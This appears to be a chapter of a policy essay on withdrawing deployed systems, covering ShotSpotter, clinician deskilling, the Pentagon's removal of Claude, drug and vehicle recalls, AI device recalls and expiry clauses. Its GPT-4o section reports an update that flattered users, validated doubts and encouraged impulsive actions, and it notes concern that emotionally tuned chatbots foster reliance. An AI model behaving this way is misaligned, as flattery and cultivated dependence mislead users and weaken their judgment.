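In late October 2026 the city announced a pilot in six police districts without naming the supplier or a start date. Critics on the council called it a delaying tactic. In an advisory referendum on 3 November, about 447,000 people voted to restart gunshot detection, roughly 128,000 more than had voted for Johnson in 2023 (Hecke, 2026, *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*). On 18 November the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The administration can therefore comply by giving an explanation, without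 buying anything before the mayoral election in February 2027.

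## Dependence: what it takes to remove a system that work is built around

Chicago's police could lose ShotSpotter overnight because people still called 911 and no other service used the alerts. A system is harder to remove when staff have stopped practising the old way of working, or when programmers have built other software on it. An organisation that depends on a system in either way can be worse off after withdrawing it than if it had never launched it.

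Suppose an office's clerks handle 100 claims a week by hand and 130 with an AI tool. After two years the office withdraws the tool, and the clerks, now out of practice, handle only 85 a week for six months before they recover. An office that never had the tool would have handled 390 more claims in those six months. The first office handled 3,120 extra claims while it used the tool, so it is still ahead if the tool's decisions were sound. If they were so bad that the clerks must redo them, the office has no gain to offset the loss. The 390 claims are part of the exit cost in the formula for starting and stopping.

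### Doctors working without the software again

One of the few measurements of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) followed four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare unaided work in the three months before the software arrived with that in the three months after.

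Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the whole drop, doctors examining 1,000 patients unaided would miss adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of them. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

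But the centres also became busier. Including the examinations that used AI, they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the rate before it arrived. Lost skill alone does not easily explain that, because the software was there to make up for it. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, but they had not assigned patients to the two periods at random and could not rule out other differences.

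The study also did not test a withdrawal, because the centres kept the software, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill after a few months without AI. But if the effect is real, regular practice did not prevent it, since doctors did nearly half the colonoscopies in the second period unaided. In that case, a hospital that planned to fall back on its doctors would overestimate them if it judged them by their results before the launch.

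### A housing score that outlived its developer's support

Some organisations keep using a system after its developer has decided to phase it out. The VI-SPDAT is a questionnaire that scores how vulnerable a homeless person is, and many communities in North America adopted it to decide who should get housing help first. The consultancy OrgCode developed it with the non-profit Community Solutions and released it in 2013. Around the start of 2021, OrgCode announced that it would phase out the tool. By then researchers had found that the same person could get quite different scores on different occasions, and that white people tended to score as more vulnerable than Black people. Los Angeles was still using it in 2023, when The Markup reported that Black and Latino people there received lower priority scores than white people.

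Communities that use the VI-SPDAT depend on having some score, not on special software, since an interviewer can ask the questions on paper. The US housing department requires communities that receive its homelessness grants to assess people in a standard way, but it does not specify a tool. A community that dropped the VI-SPDAT without a replacement would still have more applicants than homes and no approved way of choosing between them. To replace it, the community would have to get local charities to agree on a new measure, retrain interviewers and decide what to do about people already waiting on the basis of an old score. A community choosing its first tool would also have to get agreement and train interviewers, but it would have no old scores to deal with.

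OrgCode could stop updating the questionnaire, but each community had to decide for itself whether to stop using it.

### Claude at the Pentagon

The leader of the US Defense Department could order a withdrawal. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get its models approved for the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Its model Claude mainly searched and summarised large numbers of intelligence reports. By March 2026 the military was using Claude in the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

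Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a vendor should not restrict a critical military capability. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official who said it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making" (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, 2026). The company also considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

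After Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on them six months to stop (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that also bars contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

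The case is a partial test of dependence. The people in charge clearly wanted Claude gone and still had to deal with everything that relied on it, but the department moved the work to other companies' models, which is easier than going back to doing it without AI. The case cannot test whether officials ignore harm that is spread thinly or hard to see, because the order to remove Claude came from a quarrel over the vendor's conditions and nobody had shown that Claude was harming the public.

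### What had to change besides the model

Replacing the model itself was quick. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The difficulties came from approvals, connected software and people.

A new model had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in March that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. Another contractor said only that it would take months. Removing Claude accounts for only part of this work, because a department that wanted a second supplier would have had to certify one anyway, and it can keep using the approval after Claude is gone.

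The software built around Claude was a more direct loss, and one that an organisation that had never adopted Claude would not have faced. Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows that its developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of the platform. Developers within the department stood to lose AI agents they had made to search large collections of data.

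Before anyone could replace these connections, they had to find them. Software companies often use one another's products, so a contractor may not know that one of its applications relies on Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that contractors might also find it hard to be sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Complete removal could therefore cost much more than switching off the known uses.

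People had to adjust as well. Those who had worked with Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers to check. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most experienced users had the most to relearn because they had built the most elaborate workflows. Meanwhile, one official said, staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel.

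| Kind of cost | What the department had to do | How long people expected it to take |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | Install another company's model | Minutes |
| Recertifying | Put the new system through security review | Months, or 12 to 18 months by one contractor's estimate |
| Rebuilding connected software | Replace prompts, workflows and agents, and trace hidden uses | No public estimate |
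| Retraining people | Learn what the new model does badly | Longer than the swap, but no figure |

Nobody has published a total, and the most striking figure on lost productivity is a poor measure of it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's claim, made in September, that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, a twelvefold difference. But the official was comparing a commercial product with GenAI.mil, a government platform on which staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. Those restrictions would slow people down whichever company supplied the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, said by contrast that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael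 had also led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to describe the change as a success. Neither account rests on timing the same analysts on the same task before and after the switch, which would help settle the question.

### Reluctant users and moving deadlines

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. An IT contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the decision because they had only just made military users comfortable with AI. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude while they kept building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months were up. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to another supplier and making changes they could quickly undo.

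The users' doubts may have been justified, since they knew the tool better than the officials who banned it. Staff who thought the ban would not last also had good reason to put off adapting to it, even though that work would have made the tool easier to remove.

The department's procedure limited how far they could resist. In a memo of 6 March, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. The unit requesting it also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Anyone who kept using Claude without an exemption would eventually be in breach. Turner expected a flurry of waiver requests. Most staff seem to have chosen to comply, and one official explained that "no one wants to end their career over this."

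Even so, the deadline moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the March memo put the date at 2 September. A nearly identical memo from Davies on 2 April restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. On 9 July its research laboratory formally notified contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Much of the delay therefore came from passing instructions down the organisation, before some contractors had begun the technical work. Switching to other models was also slow to start. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran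 off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The courts did not stop the removal. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under one law. But he had also designated the company under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges to that designation. That court had already refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case, partly because the country was at war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority said Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). A case-by-case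 review would have given each group of users a chance to argue for an exception.

### Out in about seven months

On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, which had looked like one of the hardest parts to move, had moved months earlier. In October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a BBC report, cites several sources who told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. The department thus missed Hegseth's original deadline by more than a month and the one it set in April by only days.

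A little over seven months is a short time to remove a system from wartime intelligence work, and well under the 12 to 18 months that Saunders thought certification alone could take. His estimate was general, and the department hurried the process. The faster reviews may have created security risks that will show up later, if at all. But people who sell to an organisation or work with the system every day can also overestimate how long removal takes, particularly before anyone in charge has insisted on it. An agency that refuses to withdraw a harmful tool because removal would take years should have to explain which steps would take that long.

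The department could also move the work to other suppliers. Before the order, xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for lawful purposes in classified settings, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the order. Both companies stood to gain from Claude's removal, so this withdrawal, unusually, had organised beneficiaries. Benefit claimants harmed by an algorithm seldom have the support of a company that would win a contract if the algorithm were withdrawn.

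Hegseth also had unusual authority. Unlike the Chicago aldermen who wanted ShotSpotter, the staff who preferred Claude worked for him, and they could delay his order but not vote it down. He also did not judge Claude more leniently because it was already in use. The department had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions before Hegseth directed in January 2026 that AI contracts allow any lawful use. He then removed it over those restrictions, although they had not kept the department from using it, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. But because his demands had changed, the case does not allow a comparison of the thresholds for adopting and removing a system under the same standard.

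The removal may not be permanent. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. If Anthropic won, the department could buy Claude again, but the old workflows would not come back with it, and users would have to adjust a second time.

Some contractors had much less to undo. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investor J2 Ventures had begun replacing Claude in their military work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Lockheed Martin, a far larger company, expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Michael said in September that the Pentagon's reliance on one model had been a mistake, regardless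 of its dispute with Anthropic.

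## Recalls of medicines, cars, medical devices and chatbots

The Pentagon had to work out how to remove Claude after Hegseth ordered the removal. Regulators of medicines, cars and medical devices, by contrast, have standing procedures for correcting or withdrawing a product. If withdrawing AI systems is hard mainly because organisations lack procedures for it, withdrawal should be easy in these industries. Sometimes it is, but much of what the law calls a recall is a repair, and patients and customers have fought to keep products that a regulator or the maker wanted to remove.

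### How long harmful medicines stayed on sale

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects. Nearly all the withdrawals they found took place between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of the side effect to the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960 it was three years, and at least a quarter of those drugs were withdrawn from at least one market in the same calendar year as the report.

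These delays are a poor measure of reluctance to withdraw drugs. The first report is often one doctor's account of one patient, which might not have kept a new drug off the market either, so some of the delay came from waiting for better evidence. But the study leaves out harmful drugs that are still on sale, and its cut-off date makes recent delays look shorter, because a drug launched in 2000 could not have shown a 20-year delay by 2013. Onakpoya and colleagues found that reports of side effects now appear sooner after launch, but the time from report to withdrawal has not consistently shortened.

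Regulators and companies often withdrew medicines on weak evidence. For 71 per cent of the medicines, the best evidence before the withdrawal consisted of case reports, which have no comparison group. Such reports of harm were enough to end many drugs, although a company could not win approval today with similar reports of benefit. This counts against the idea that stopping always takes stronger evidence than refusing, though nobody knows how many drugs stayed on the market despite equally bad reports. Some withdrawn drugs remained on sale in other countries. Only 43 of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some may have been withdrawn in few countries because few had approved them, since Onakpoya and colleagues did not know where each drug had been approved.

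### Two drugs that patients defended

A drug that damages the liver has few defenders once doctors know about the damage. Regulators have had more trouble withdrawing drugs that turned out to have no proven benefit. In the United States, some of these reached patients through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early signs that it works while further trials continue.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Avastin in this way for a form of advanced breast cancer on 22 February 2008 (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). Early studies had found a modest effect on tumour growth. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, the later trial did not show that the drug helped women live longer, and it could cause life-threatening side effects. In July 2010 the agency's outside advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove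 the approval. The FDA's drug centre proposed doing so in December, and the maker, Genentech, asked for a hearing.

Patients and their families spoke against the FDA at the hearing in June 2011. Terry Kalley, whose wife was taking Avastin, called the hearing "a death trial, not of Avastin but of these women", the Associated Press (2011) reported. Kalley had founded a group to lobby for the drug and said the group took no money from Roche, Genentech's owner. Women whose cancer had stopped growing had good reason to credit Avastin, but they could not know how they would have done without it, and women who had died despite taking it could not testify. The advisers again voted for withdrawal, this time 6 to 0, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval on 18 November.

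Many doctors had already cut back on prescribing Avastin for breast cancer before her decision. A Genentech spokeswoman said the share of new patients receiving the drug fell from about 60 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent after the July 2010 vote, according to KFF Health News' *Patients, Scientists In Different Corners For Cancer Drug Fight*. The withdrawal was also only partial, because Avastin remained approved for other cancers. Doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, though insurers had less reason to pay.

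Makena took longer to withdraw. The FDA approved this hormone injection in 2011 to prevent premature births in women who had already had one, on condition that the company carry out a second study. That study, published in 2019, did not confirm a benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and a hearing followed two years later. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR testifies for FDA Advisory Committee about withdrawing approval of Makena* records that the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

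Covis, the company selling Makena, argued that the second study had tested the wrong women. Black women, who are at higher risk of premature birth, made up 59 per cent of participants in the original US study but only 7 per cent in the international one, TribLive reported. Covis wanted to keep selling Makena to the women at highest risk while it ran another trial. Yolanda Lawson, an obstetrician, told the advisers that doctors who managed such patients every day needed the drug. The Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance made similar arguments. It was harder to classify than Kalley's group because the National Consumers League led it but Covis had helped pay to set it up, according to Associated Press' *FDA pushes to remove pregnancy drug, company pushes back* (2022). The argument about Black women was a serious reason to run a new trial, but it did not show that the drug worked. Makena also had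 risks, including blood clots and depression.

In both cases the FDA applied roughly the test it uses for new drugs. Robert Califf, its commissioner in 2023, said that the benefits of an approved drug must outweigh its risks. Had the second Makena study come first, the agency would presumably have refused the drug. The thresholds for refusing a drug and withdrawing it were therefore close on paper. But a company that disputes a refusal cannot sell the drug in the meantime, whereas Covis could sell Makena for the 30 months between the proposal to withdraw it and the decision. US government programmes spent $700 million on the drug between 2018 and late 2022.

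Congress tried to shorten this period in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. Before then, the law entitled the company to a hearing but did not set out the procedure (Troutman, 2024). Now the FDA must explain a proposed withdrawal and offer the company a meeting and a written appeal. It must also take public comments and, if the company asks, consult outside advisers. The agency first used these steps to withdraw Pepaxto, a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

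| Drug and use | Approved | Withdrawal proposed | Final decision | Time from proposal to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena, premature birth | 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

Pepaxto was an easy first test of the law because few current users were left to defend the drug. Its maker was no longer selling it in the United States, Healthcare Purchasing News noted. Even so, Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says* reports that the withdrawal took more than 60 meetings, according to Richard Pazdur, the FDA's head of cancer medicine. The law may help more with a drug that patients still want, but we can't tell from Pepaxto's case.

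The FDA seldom has to force a drug off the market. Fortune (2023) reported that before Makena, companies had withdrawn drugs with accelerated approval themselves once the agency made clear that it would order their removal. (Avastin had lost only one of its uses.) The power to force a withdrawal can therefore matter a great deal even when a regulator rarely uses it. Few government departments that run algorithms face anyone with that power.

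### Recalled cars that stayed on the road

Tesla's largest recall, in December 2023, covered about two million vehicles, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. It concerned Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had spent two years investigating crashes and thought that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent the cars a software update with more warnings and checks. The cars stayed on the road, and owners went on using Autopilot. In April 2024 the agency opened a second investigation, into whether the update had worked, because drivers had crashed in updated cars.

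Tesla stopped including Autopilot in new cars in the US and Canada in January 2026, weeks after California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that the name misled buyers. Tesla was also trying to sell more subscriptions to its costlier Full Self-Driving software. The advertising dispute and the company's commercial interests therefore seem to have led Tesla to stop including Autopilot, which a safety recall of two million cars had not done.

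The same California department had stopped Cruise's driverless taxis about three weeks after a crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide.

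Because Cruise needed a permit, the suspension meant it could not run driverless cars in California again until it had satisfied the department, whereas Tesla's customers could use Autopilot throughout the federal investigation. Cruise's passengers could also take other taxis, and few had probably come to depend on the service, which had won permission to charge for rides at all hours only that August. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 and merged the business into its work on driver assistance. In October 2025 it announced a car for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road, so some of Cruise's technology may return in private vehicles.

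Cruise's recall that November changed the software in 950 cars, while Tesla's covered two million. Yet Cruise's service ended and Autopilot continued. Most car recalls are repairs, so a large number of them is evidence that carmakers can fix products they have already sold, but not that they can withdraw them.

### Medical devices that use AI

Recalls of medical devices need the same caution, because a recalled device may stay in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls, which involved only 60 of the devices, or 6.3 per cent. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the recalls. The average of three recalls per recalled device suggests that most stayed in use after the first, since a product withdrawn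 from the market would be unlikely to be recalled several more times, although one fault can produce more than one recall number. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for comparable devices in general. One likely reason is that nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but need not test it on patients beforehand. Use in hospitals is then the first demanding test. The many early recalls may therefore be better evidence that devices enter the market easily than that regulators can easily remove them.

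Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after allowing for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. If companies recalled 4 in 100 validated devices, they would recall about 10 in 100 similar devices without validation. Devices from publicly traded companies had almost six times the odds of a recall compared with those from other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, but their devices may also be used in more hospitals, where more people can find faults.

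Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied a largely overlapping set of 903 devices and found a weaker link. Companies had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, however, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and both estimates were highly uncertain. The two papers' findings may differ less than they seem to, because Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users had reported. If poor testing leads to recalls by letting such problems through, that adjustment hides part of its effect.

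Their results also suggest that some of these recalls had little to do with AI. Companies recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone. A scanner can overheat or break even when its algorithm works properly. Software is also easy to change, and Lee and colleagues counted updates only if companies had labelled them as recalls. The count may therefore miss many of the corrections that most resemble those a public agency would make to an algorithm.

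### One update undone and one model defended

OpenAI has tried to withdraw versions of the same chatbot model three times. The first withdrawal was quick, the second failed and the third was permanent. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. Free users had it back overnight, The Decoder (2025) reported, and paying users were due to follow on the 29th.

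On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. People protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of these posts, all in English and dated 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user with a creative business called the loss "a huge blow". Another had named the chatbot and felt that the character no longer existed on the new model: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss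 users' rights (28 against 15 per cent), but any difference in how often they expressed grief was within the margin of error. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had made the change, and the company might have avoided that anger by keeping both models available for a period.

Attachment seems to have varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found attachment in 78 per cent of Japanese posts from the first two days (58 of 74) and 38 per cent of English ones (29 of 76). Naito argues that once users are attached to a model, its provider has less time to change or remove it without a backlash. The sample is small and mostly from one platform, so it shows how some people protested but not how most Japanese or English-speaking users felt.

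*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) has the largest collection, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages, and covers the protest up to March 2026. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2 per cent of the posts that could be classified were mainly about switching to something else. A language model classified the posts, and Wu had not finished checking its reliability.

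These posts came from a small fraction of the service's hundreds of millions of users. Wu's sample came from 6,270 accounts, with about ten posts each, and Lai's came from 381. As Olson would expect, the many users who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to campaign for it. Many of the protesters were also paying customers who could cancel, which claimants assessed by a government algorithm cannot do.

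Switching models was technically simple for OpenAI both times, so the effort required does not explain why April and August went so differently. In April, users who disliked the update wanted the version they had used a few days earlier, and the rollback restored it, whereas the August withdrawal took away the version they knew. Users' preference for what they already had, which the endowment effect would predict, therefore made the update easy to remove and GPT-4o hard to remove. Nobody had built working habits around the three-day-old update, but GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. The April rollback is good evidence that a company can act fast, but weak evidence that an established system is easy to withdraw.

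OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and did not reverse its decision this time, even though Wu found that posting peaked around that date. OpenAI (2026) had given two weeks' notice, saying that newer models now had more of the warmth users missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because most people on the free service could not choose the model. Still, users had had six months to move, and the delay may have weakened the defence of GPT-4o, as Coate and Morris's theory predicts for a suspended policy, because most of those who could adapt had done so. Developers could also still use a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

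The attachment that made people defend GPT-4o was also a reason for concern. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The people most at risk from a companion chatbot may be the ones asking to keep it, whereas people harmed by a faulty benefits algorithm would be glad to see it withdrawn. However, OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure, so the case does not show how much evidence of harm the company would have needed to remove the model.

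### What these industries have that public agencies often lack

Recalls work as well as they do because the law sets out in advance who must act and what they must do, whereas agencies that run algorithms usually have to decide this during a scandal.

| Part of a recall system | How it works for products | The usual position for a public-sector algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A named authority | The FDA withdrew Makena over its maker's objections | The agency that runs the system decides, unless a court steps in |
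| A duty to report harm | Manufacturers must report device problems to the FDA | Officials may keep a warning to themselves, as they did with Robodebt |
| A register of units | A carmaker can trace affected cars by their identification numbers | Most governments in Redden and colleagues' study published no list of systems |
| A remedy for the owner | US carmakers normally fix safety defects free of charge | Most owners in Johnson and colleagues' cases did not revisit past decisions |

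The EU AI Act will extend part of these recall arrangements to some AI systems, including duties on providers to correct or withdraw them. But copying the rest would not be enough, because public agencies differ from car buyers and drug companies.

The FDA did not develop Makena, but a department reviewing an algorithm is usually judging its own system, so the authority to order a withdrawal would have to sit outside the department. A recall's remedy can also go to someone other than the person harmed. A driver usually owns the dangerous car and gets the repair, but the agency owns the benefits algorithm. A vendor could replace the software free of charge and leave every wrongly rejected claimant unpaid.

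Reporting depends on somebody noticing the harm. A patient knows which drug she took, and her doctor may connect it with a new symptom. Claimants often don't know that an AI system was used on their claim, so a duty to report would work only if the agency also had to tell people about the system and look for errors itself.

Recall law also depends on agreement about what counts as a defect. A regulator with recall powers could have ordered Arkansas to correct the coding mistake that cut some people's care. It would have had no obvious grounds to act on the other cuts, because the algorithm was working as designed.

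## Expiry dates, trials and exit terms

No regulator can recall most public-sector algorithms, but an agency can plan for withdrawing one itself. The best time to do this is before launch, when the system has few defenders and staff still know how to work without it. Officials can give the system an expiry date, launch it as a trial, agree on the evidence that would end it, or write a contract that costs little to end. Each measure addresses a different reason agencies are reluctant to withdraw a system.

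### Making withdrawal the default

If a deployed AI system has an expiry date, officials have to act to keep it, so an official who would rather not decide lets it end by doing nothing.

Most research on expiry dates concerns laws. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens by default, but that the default matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort. As early as the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry warned in a debate on import duties that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal.

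Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each independently have a 50 per cent chance of wanting to end a law. A permanent law ends only if all three agree, which is a 12.5 per cent chance, while a law that needs renewal ends if any of them refuses, which is an 87.5 per cent chance. In practice the difference is smaller, because the three are not independent and Congress can override a veto. Chicago's mayor had a similar advantage when the ShotSpotter contract ran out, because he could end the system by refusing to renew it. But a useful system can also lapse this way, because one party can withhold its agreement to get something else it wants.

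An expiry date should also force a review. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would make Congress debate the need for an army and vote on it in public. Gersen is less sure, because legislators may examine a renewal less closely than a new law, and may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one. If councils behave the same way, an expiry date could lead them to launch a doubtful tool because it is "only for two years".

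Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether expiry dates win support. They asked 1,639 US adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients. Some of the laws had no end date, some had a fixed one, and some would end or continue depending on an evaluation. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The danger that expiry dates encourage careless launches may therefore be modest, though people reading about laws may not behave like councillors buying software.

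Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting legislation* that expiry dates damage the political process and lack the benefits claimed for them. In Kysar's view, they do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Expiry dates can also hide costs. Underhill and Ayres describe how temporary provisions cut the projected ten-year cost of the 2017 US tax law from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, while critics expected Congress to renew them. Congress made most of the temporary income tax cuts permanent in 2025. A department could similarly show its council the price of a two-year AI contract while planning to keep the system for ten years.

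### What happened when American laws ran out

An expiry date gives a policy's opponents another chance to end it, but they still have to organise. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. By contrast, when surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire in late 2005, Congress extended them for three months and then renewed most of them in March 2006. Both outcomes suited the better organised side. Gun owners and manufacturers wanted the ban to end, and security agencies wanted to keep their powers, whereas most people under surveillance never learn of it.

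Congress had also extended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act past several expiry dates. It let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. In April 2026 Republican defections defeated extensions of five years and 18 months, and Congress passed a second short extension hours before the deadline, Michigan Public (2026) reported. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called such extensions "a regular ritual". But Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

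The surveillance continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and a court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Collection can therefore continue until about 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. An expiry date for an AI system could fail in the same way if it ended the council's permission to use the system but not a contract that ran for another year.

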